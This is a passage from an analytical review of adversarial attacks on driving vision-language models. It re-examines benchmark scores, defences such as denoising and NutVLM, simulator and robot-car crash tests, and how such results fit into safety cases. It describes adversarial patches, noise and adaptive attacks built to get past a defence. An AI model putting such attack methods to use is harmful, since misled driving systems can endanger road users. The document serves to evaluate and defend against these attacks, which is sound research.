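Wang and colleagues suggest that models with higher clean scores tend to be less robust. Their evidence is how five models performed on the Dolphins benchmark under CAD:

| Model | Clean | Under CAD | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.61 | 33.90 | 13.71 | 28.8% |
| LLaVA | 45.50 | 36.90 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 34.67 | 10.21 | 22.7% |
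| InstructBLIP | 41.69 | 32.34 | 9.35 | 22.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.21 | 26.82 | 3.39 | 11.2% |

(Their text gives LLaVA's loss as 13.50 percent, but the scores imply 18.9 percent, and only that figure fits the average they report for the four general models.)

The best model lost the most under attack and the worst lost the least, which gives some support to the suggestion that better models lose more. With only five models, though, this is weak evidence. The Spearman correlation between clean score and relative loss is 0.7, and about one in eight random orderings would give a correlation at least that high.

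MiniGPT-4's score also had less room to fall, because even a model that ignored the images would earn some points. If that floor is 25 points for every model, MiniGPT-4 started 5.2 points above it and lost 65 percent of that margin, while GPT-4o lost 61 percent of a much larger one. If the floor is 20 points, the losses are 33 and 50 percent of the margin, and GPT-4o looks worse again. We need each model's text-only score to settle the comparison.

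A model's score under attack also matters when choosing a model. GPT-4o under attack still scored higher than MiniGPT-4 did on clean images. But GPT-4o lost its lead under CAD, where LLaVA and Dolphins both scored higher, Dolphins by less than a point.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the false scene descriptions that guide CAD, and also to grade answers. The descriptions may therefore have steered the attack towards mistakes that GPT-4o is prone to make. This is worth checking, because GPT-4o was clearly weaker than InstructBLIP only under CAD. Under nine of the ten other attacks they tried, GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 2.1 points, while InstructBLIP lost between 4.4 and 5.8. Under the tenth, AnyAttack, both lost about eight.

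InstructBLIP's losses also call for caution, because they are so similar across attacks that its clean score may have been too high by chance. Peng and colleagues measured lower clean scores for the same model, close to its scores here under the weaker attacks.

The ADvLM experiments don't show the pattern either. Zhang and colleagues gave four general models the same noise, developed on DriveLM:

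| Model | Clean | Under ADvLM | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 49.89 | 35.13 | 29.6% |
| LLaVA | 48.77 | 30.83 | 36.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46.23 | 30.52 | 34.0% |
| MMGPT | 45.58 | 37.43 | 17.9% |

MiniGPT-4's score barely changed under CAD but fell by a third here, where the questions were different and its starting score was much higher. Its apparent robustness in the CAD experiment was probably due largely to its low starting score.

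These results all concern models from 2023 and 2024. Papers from 2026 have mostly continued to attack older models. For example, the October 2026 comparison of video models used Dolphins, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. There appear to be no published adversarial driving-question results for models released in 2026, and the older figures don't show whether current models would perform better or worse. Newer models may extract more reliable evidence from an image, but if they also depend on the image for more of their answers, altering it could affect more of those answers.

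### Testing a defence

A defence is anything added to a model to limit the damage from attacks. Wang and colleagues tried eight on images altered with CAD. Some process the image first, for example by compressing it or removing noise. Others add cautious wording to the prompt or correct extreme recommendations in the answer. These are the final scores for a selection:

| Defence | Dolphins under CAD | DriveLM under CAD |
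|---|---|---|
| None | 34.67 | 46.32 |
| Denoising (NRP) | 39.61 | 46.74 |
| Safety reminders in the prompt | 35.60 | 46.75 |
| Correcting extreme answers | 35.21 | 48.03 |
| JPEG compression | 31.80 | 44.76 |
| Smoothing (total variation minimisation) | 26.05 | 44.24 |

Denoising recovered about half of the score Dolphins had lost under attack, but only 6 percent of what DriveLM had lost, so a defence that works on one model may do almost nothing for another. With smoothing, Dolphins scored much worse than under the attack alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such methods removing useful information from the image along with the noise.

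Testing the defences on clean images would check that explanation. If smoothing also lowered Dolphins' clean score by eight or nine points, the lost detail would account for the damage. Clean tests matter even more for a defence that seems to work, because most images a car receives will not be under attack. Let $B$ be the points a defence gains on attacked images, $C$ the points it costs on clean ones, and $p$ the share of images under attack. The defence raises the average score only if

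$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Denoising raised Dolphins' score on attacked images by 4.94 points. If it lowered the score on clean images by just one point, it would improve the average only if attackers altered more than about 17 percent of all images. A carmaker might use denoising even if attacks were rarer, since one missed red light can do more harm than many slightly worse descriptions, but it needs to know the drop on clean images, $C$, to decide.

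One of the eight defences tried to detect altered images and replaced those it detected with the clean originals, which no car would have. Even so, it raised Dolphins' score by only half a point, to 35.17, so the detector must have missed most of the harmful images.

To avoid worse results on clean images, Peng and colleagues' defence, NutVLM, first classifies each image as clean, patched or covered in noise. It applies the grey masking only to patched images and adds corrective text to the prompt for noisy ones. It can still misclassify an image, for example by treating a clean one as patched and hiding a real sign. Peng and colleagues report an F1 score of 73.94 percent for the detection, so errors are common. The average improvement was 1.06 percent against noise and 3.83 percent against patches. Their headline figure of 4.89 percent equals the sum of these two numbers, although a single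 image would normally benefit from only one of the two repairs.

Defences also need tests against an attacker who knows about them. Let $g$ be the defence, $f$ the model and $s$ the score. In most published tests, the attacker chooses a perturbation $d_0$ to harm the unprotected model, and the researchers add the defence afterwards. Somebody who expects the defence can search for a change that still does harm after the image has passed through it. The best such change is at least as damaging:

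$$\min_{\|d\| \le e} s\big(f(g(x+d))\big) \;\le\; s\big(f(g(x+d_0))\big)$$

The usual test therefore gives an upper limit on how well the defence protects the model, and the true protection may be close to that limit or far below it. Denoising might fail, for example, if the attacker moved the harmful signal from fine-grained noise into broader patterns that the denoiser leaves alone.

Stored items can't show whether a defence withstands attacks designed to defeat it, because they predate the defence. CADA can show that a defence helps against CAD as it was in January 2025. To test against newly designed attacks, the defence's developers would have to publish it and let others attack the whole system, with enough time and computing power for a failed attack to be evidence that the defence works.

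### What a comparison table has to state

A reader can judge a table of models under attack only if it gives, for each row:

- the exact version of the model, as Hua and colleagues do for GPT-4o-mini, since a commercial model can change without changing its name;
- the clean and attacked scores on the same questions, with the text-only and unoptimised controls, the number of scenes and a margin of error;
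- the surrogate, and any encoder or other component that it shares with the model under test;
- the attacker's access, the perturbation budget and the number of queries or search steps;
- every attack tried, including the failures, and whether the reported score is an average or the worst result;
- any part that the model itself played in creating the items or grading the answers;
- for a defended model, its clean score with the defence switched on and its score against an attack that took the defence into account.

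Table cells for impossible tests should stay visibly empty. The models must also be comparable. For their comparative study, Fernandez and colleagues chose three models from a survey of more than 20 driving VLMs. They wanted publicly available systems that used only cameras and differed in how they combined vision with language. Leaving out models that also use laser scanners made the comparison fairer, but the results don't cover cars with these scanners.

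## From wrong answers to wrong driving

A model that calls a red light green has failed a question, but the car crashes only if more goes wrong afterwards. The answer has to influence the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. The error has to last long enough to take the car somewhere dangerous, and no other sensor, safety rule or human driver may correct it in time. For one encounter with an attack, the chance of a crash by this route is

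$$P(\text{crash}) = P(W) \times P(U \mid W) \times P(L \mid W, U) \times P(N \mid W, U, L)$$

Here $W$ is a wrong answer, $U$ an unsafe path, $L$ an error that lasts, and $N$ no correction. If the four probabilities are 40, 50, 50 and 10 percent, the attack causes a crash in 1 percent of encounters. If the car cannot correct the error, the last probability rises to 100 percent and the same wrong answers cause a crash in 10 percent of encounters.

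A question benchmark estimates only $P(W)$, the probability of a wrong answer. A low $P(W)$ doesn't guarantee safe driving, because a model can answer correctly and still choose a bad path.

### What stored images leave out

Stored driving images were recorded on past drives, so a model's answers cannot change them. If a model answers "drive on" at a red light, the next image still shows the car where the original driver stopped it. The benchmark therefore measures the first error but not its consequences.

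The consequences of a wrong answer can be worse than the first error suggests. A car travelling at 50 km/h with its heading wrong by two degrees drifts about 24 centimetres sideways in half a second, which hardly matters. After three seconds it has drifted almost 1.5 metres and may be leaving its lane, where the camera shows a view unlike most of the training images. The consequences can also be milder, since a misleading billboard, for example, soon passes out of view and the model gets another chance to interpret the road correctly.

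The order of the errors also matters. Suppose two attacks each mislead a model in half of all frames, one in every second frame and the other in long unbroken runs. Both get the same score on stored questions. But a car that acts only on answers repeated for three consecutive frames would ignore the errors from the first attack and act on those from the second.

### LMDrive in the simulator

To see what happens after the first error, Wang and colleagues used the attack behind CADA on LMDrive while it drove in CARLA. The simulator's driving score combines the share of the route that the car completes with an infraction score, which falls when the car does something hazardous, such as running a red light. These are averages over three runs, with the spread between runs:

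| | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49.29 ± 0.53 | 59.32% ± 6.69 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |
| CAD | 39.99 ± 0.85 | 54.59% ± 2.10 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |

The driving score fell by 9.3 points, or 19 percent. In one example, LMDrive drove straight along a road without the attack, but turned left and hit a fence when attacked.

With only three runs per condition, the small spreads in driving score may be partly luck. Across all twelve conditions that Wang and colleagues tested, including ten other attacks, the typical spread was about 2.9 points, which gives a margin of error of about 4.6 points for the difference between two conditions. CAD's effect is clearly larger, but the effects of seven of the ten other attacks could be due to chance. It is also unclear from the table how much of CAD's effect came from infractions and how much from unfinished routes,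 since both varied a lot between the clean runs.

LMDrive has a laser scanner as well as cameras. CAD altered only the camera images, but the scanner evidently didn't prevent the damage. A laser scanner can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and it protects the car from a misled model only if some part of the system can act on the scanner's data independently of the model.

CAD was the strongest attack both on the questions and in the simulator, but question scores did not identify which of the other ten attacks did the most harm in the simulator. Among those ten, AnyAttack lowered Dolphins' question score the most but came sixth in the simulator, while an attack called SGA came eighth on the questions and first in the simulator. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.35. This small comparison does not show that attacks which do well on questions do badly on the road,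 because most of the simulator differences are within the noise and the two tests used different models.

### Two small robot cars

Wang and colleagues also tested two small robot cars, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a model road that they had built. Printed adversarial patches were on a stop sign and on another small vehicle in the road. A run succeeded if the car completed its route without a collision:

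| | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The success rate fell from 72 to 11 percent. Wang and colleagues call this a drop of 61.11 percent, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 85 percent. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such experiments. The rates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of about 49 to 88 percent without patches and 3 to 33 percent with them.

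The experiment shows that a printed object can cause a collision when a driving VLM controls a vehicle, but it is weak evidence about commercial cars. Dolphins processed the scene and produced commands such as "keep going straight", which LLaMA, a general language model, converted into wheel speeds and steering angles. Both models were prompted for this job without any training for it, and the cars failed five of 18 runs even without patches. Both vehicles carry radar, but the control chain that Wang and colleagues describe has no separate collision check that could overrule the models. Without such a check, the last probability in the formula above is close to 100 percent.

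The experiment also had no control using ordinary printed pictures of the same size in the same places. The patches may have caused some of the failures simply by covering part of the stop sign or making the other vehicle look unfamiliar.

### A closed-loop benchmark

Dolphins and several other driving VLMs produce text, which can't control a car directly. In *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the driving VLM receives camera images and describes what the car should do, and a general model converts the description into three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. CARLA uses these to move the car and returns new images, so each decision affects the next.

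The translator was either LLaMA, which works with text, or LLaVA, which also accepts images. It either generated the three numbers freely or picked them from a prepared list. Zhang and colleagues tested four driving VLMs on 220 routes and repeated each experiment ten times. No combination drove well. The cars completed 2.7 to 13.0 percent of the routes without a violation, with driving scores of 32.9 to 43.8.

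The choice of translator mattered about as much as the choice of driving VLM. When the translator picked from the list, Dolphins completed 10.0 percent of the routes without a violation with LLaMA as the translator, but 2.7 percent with LLaVA. The score therefore measures the pair of models, and a low score may be only partly due to the driving VLM.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same four models on a JetBot and a LIMO as well. The cars followed lanes on a small track, moving for half a second at a time before taking the next picture. In the table, each driving score is an average over the four translator settings, and each robot-car figure is an average over both cars. The last column comes from the closed questions in *AutoTrust*, with unaltered images:

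| Driving VLM | Driving score in CARLA | Route completed by robot cars | Accuracy on closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 42.4 | 84% | not tested |
| DriveLM | 39.4 | 44% | 53.6% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 36.4 | 60% | 35.0% |
| Dolphins | 35.2 | 32% | 52.7% |

The models' rankings differ across the three tests. EM-VLM4AD was far behind DriveLM and Dolphins on the questions, slightly ahead of Dolphins in the simulator, and ahead of both on the robot cars. Only three models appear in all three tests, and the two groups may have used different versions of DriveLM, so these results only suggest that question scores may be a poor guide to driving performance.

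Another possible explanation for EM-VLM4AD's good driving is that the translator, which also receives the camera images or a text description of them, does some of the driving itself. A run with the driving VLM's command left blank would show how much, serving the same purpose as a text-only run in a question benchmark.

The benchmark's other half consists of 220 "threat scenarios", which are difficult traffic situations rather than altered images. The driving VLM first answers questions about an ordinary scene, including which factors could affect what happens next, and a program uses the answers to build a more dangerous version. This is an interesting way to find a model's weak points, but the published results need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Each of the 16 driving scores for the threat scenarios equals the corresponding ordinary score reduced by a whole-number percentage.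 DriveLM's score, for example, falls by 22 percent ($39.41 \times 0.78 = 30.74$). Separate simulator runs would almost never produce this pattern, and the paper's main text doesn't explain it. The text also gives the average drop in driving score as 26.1 percent, but the scores in the table imply an average of 13.4 percent and a largest single drop of 26.0 percent.

These tests used driving VLMs from 2023 and 2024. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let newer general models control a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, with a human ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second, covering 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, or about 1.5 km/h. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45 percent at best, and two other models completed no more than 11 percent. The test involved no attack, and most models failed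 without one, so an attack would have made little difference to their driving.

### Errors that last several frames

In their comparison of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, Fernandez and colleagues measured how long an attack's effect lasts. In one simulated scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, with an adversarial patch on a bus shelter. In the other, it drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, with a patch on a billboard. They took a frame every half second and recorded whether the model recommended the unsafe action. Over both scenes, Dolphins did so in 76.0 percent of frames, LeapVAD in 75.0 percent and OmniDrive in 73.5 percent. These rates are too close to rank the models.

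The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and the scene. That is about three seconds or more, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel about 25 metres. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that waiting for the recommendations from three to five frames to agree wouldn't protect the car. This is the strongest evidence so far that errors from an attack can last, which stored questions about single images can't show.

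The models do differ when the results are broken down by distance. Between 10 and 25 metres from the crossing, where the car must commit to braking, OmniDrive recommended the unsafe action in 82 to 91 percent of frames, and LeapVAD's rate was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than the other models' rates. OmniDrive has the lowest rate overall but the highest in this range, where it matters most. This difference would not show up in an average over all distances, or over a question set with no record of distance.

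Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they report the model's recommendations, not crashes. The car seems to have continued on its course whatever the model recommended. On the motorway, the unsafe action was to turn right, towards a concrete barrier, and a car that obeyed would probably have hit the barrier before the model could repeat the recommendation seven times. The study therefore measures how long a model stays misled while the car follows a fixed course, not how often a collision would follow.

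### Correct perception, wrong action

The same experiments show why a perception question can miss a dangerous error. At the crossing, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 percent of the attacked frames, while it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4 percent. Assuming that both figures cover the same frames, they must overlap:

$$48.2\% + 68.4\% - 100\% = 16.6\%$$

In at least a sixth of the frames, LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian but still instructed the car to drive on. On the motorway, by the same calculation, its output mentioned the barrier but recommended turning towards it in at least a third of the frames. Fernandez and colleagues detected these mentions by keyword search, which might also count a sentence such as "there are no pedestrians", so the true fractions could be smaller.

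Kong and colleagues found a similar gap with adversarial paintwork on a vehicle in simulated images. The paintwork misled Dolphins on 78 percent of planning questions, 56 percent of prediction questions and 28 percent of perception questions. Random paintwork changed the wording of the answers a lot but never counted as a successful attack, which makes the result more convincing. If perception errors caused all the planning errors, the attack should have succeeded at least as often on perception questions. Either the paintwork affected planning more directly, or the perception questions covered things that the paintwork didn't affect. The attack would have looked far less harmful on a benchmark made up mostly of perception questions than on one made up of planning questions.

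### Do question scores predict driving?

The best evidence linking wrong answers to wrong driving comes from *DriveHierarchy*, which tests the same models on three levels of questions and in closed-loop driving. The Spearman correlation between question-answering and driving performance was 0.664 for the first level, which tests whether a model recognises what is in the scene. It was 0.596 for the second, which requires the model to combine information about the scene, and 0.418 for the third, which tests higher-level reasoning. The models that drove best, including Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion, were also among the best at answering questions.

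Question scores only partly predict driving. Squaring the correlations shows that the three levels account for 44, 36 and 17 percent of the variation in driving ranks. The reasoning questions predict driving worst, which is surprising because they look closest to what a driver does. *DriveHierarchy* concludes that recognising and combining what is in the scene are still the main bottlenecks for driving. Another possibility is that models can answer many reasoning questions from their wording alone, as they could with DriveBench's planning questions, which would make the scores a weaker measure of how well a model uses the camera.

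Correlations like these are also imprecise when a study compares few models. With 15 models, for example, a coefficient of 0.418 would be compatible with no relationship, and the gap between 0.664 and 0.418 could be due to chance.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) makes the case against relying on answers by testing whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. The researchers used nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives, to build DriveMind, a collection of driving questions with reasoning that matches the correct plan. They trained VLMs on DriveMind, then removed parts of the information. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. The models' attention, a measure of which parts of the input they draw on, also went mainly to those data. The paper proposes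 that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

If that is right, an attack could make a model describe a red light as green without changing the path, or change the path while the description stays correct. But the experiment tested whether models *need* the reasoning, and a model that can do without it might still follow it when it is present. A more direct test would be to replace the reasoning with a false account and check whether the path changes. The result also may not apply to systems such as DriveLM-Agent, which receives its earlier answers as context for later ones.

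*When and How Severely* found that the planned path moved much further when a disturbance also changed the model's written reasoning. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it looks like the opposite, because a badly damaged image can change the reasoning and the path separately, without either causing the other. In that case, a wrong answer would still be a useful warning sign, but correcting it wouldn't correct the driving.

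None of this evidence settles whether an attack that lowers a model's answer score also makes that model drive worse, which is what a user of an adversarial benchmark wants to know. *DriveHierarchy* compares different models on unaltered scenes, and no published study appears to measure both effects on the same drives. Researchers could do so by attacking a model in the simulator, asking it the benchmark's questions at regular intervals, and comparing how often it chooses an unsafe path after wrong answers and after correct ones. The rate after wrong answers would estimate $P(U \mid W)$, and the rate after correct answers would serve as the baseline.

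### What developers and regulators use as evidence

Carmakers support an automated car's approval with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Every claim in it needs evidence. In October 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to many carmakers, launched Halos SAFE, a framework for producing such evidence. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that it combines simulation, tests of the software and hardware, road trials and monitoring of cars in use, and that regulators can trace each result to a specific test. The framework covers systems from driver assistance to robotaxis. In a short description, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA presents it as a way to test driving scenarios in simulation against safety requirements.

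Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give a fuller account of what seems to be the same framework under an earlier name. Each requirement states a behaviour and a rate. One of their examples allows a single camera error relevant to lane changes in 10,000 hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about three times as many hours without an error. If the true rate is one failure in $T$ hours, the chance of $n$ hours without any is $e^{-n/T}$, so

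$$e^{-n/T} \le 0.05 \quad \text{requires} \quad n \ge 3T$$

If a model answered all 18,808 items in CADA correctly, its error rate could still be as high as one in 6,269 by the same rule. This assumes the items are independent, which they aren't. A car that made one such decision per second would make 6,269 of them in under two hours.

Adding more items wouldn't solve the problem, because the data must also match the conditions customers will encounter. Topan and colleagues note that a dataset with too much motorway driving can't support claims about city junctions. An adversarial dataset is unrepresentative on purpose, so even a very large one can't be used to estimate a failure rate on the road.

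Whether a test needs a closed loop depends on the claim being tested. Topan and colleagues accept recorded data for checking that a car doesn't brake for obstacles that aren't there, since the false alarm is the failure. For collisions at junctions, they require a closed-loop simulation in which other road users react to the car and the camera images are realistic. They also require checks on the simulator, such as replaying a real drive and measuring how much the simulated result differs from the real one.

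The framework draws on several standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a camera system misreading an unusual sign. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. NVIDIA has also had its engineering process certified under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard.

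In its descriptions of the framework, NVIDIA doesn't list question answering, adversarial or otherwise, among the evidence, or say that any of these standards require it. NVIDIA only summarises the standards, so this is indirect evidence of what they require. Its account doesn't rule the method out either. A developer could submit adversarial question results to support a suitable claim, but would have to show that they are relevant to it.

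### Adversarial questions in a safety case

These benchmarks are best suited to finding hazards. A safety case has to list what could make the system fail, and an adversarial item that the model gets wrong is a concrete candidate for that list. Topan and colleagues already alter recorded drives to create rare situations, for example by adding a vehicle that blocks the view or changing the weather. The same process could add misleading signs and patches. Questions take little compute, so a developer can screen thousands of scenes with them and simulate only the scenes where the model failed, plus a random sample of those where it answered correctly. The developer should include that sample because LeapVAD's results suggest that a model can describe a scene correctly and still choose a dangerous action.

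The same items can serve as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. If a new version of the model fails 50 items that the previous version passed, engineers have a reason to investigate before release, even though nobody knows how many crashes the change would cause. Because the items are fixed, passing them doesn't show that the new version resists attacks designed for it.

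Occasionally, a wrong answer is itself the failure a claim is about. A car might use a VLM to tell a remote operator why it has stopped, or to decide whether a temporary sign applies to it. Results on adversarial questions could directly support a claim that misleading text doesn't corrupt these answers, provided the test uses the same cameras, prompts and software as the car.

A safety case also needs a different argument for attacks than for chance failures. A developer can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, but an attacker who finds a billboard that works can use it every day at the busiest junction. The developer therefore has to argue that feasible attacks don't lead to harm, however often they occur. For the misleading billboard, the developer can use question results to identify designs that change the model's answer. The developer would then have to use closed-loop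 simulation to show what the whole car does, including the independent safety checks that NVIDIA pairs with its driving model, and confirm the simulation results on a closed track.
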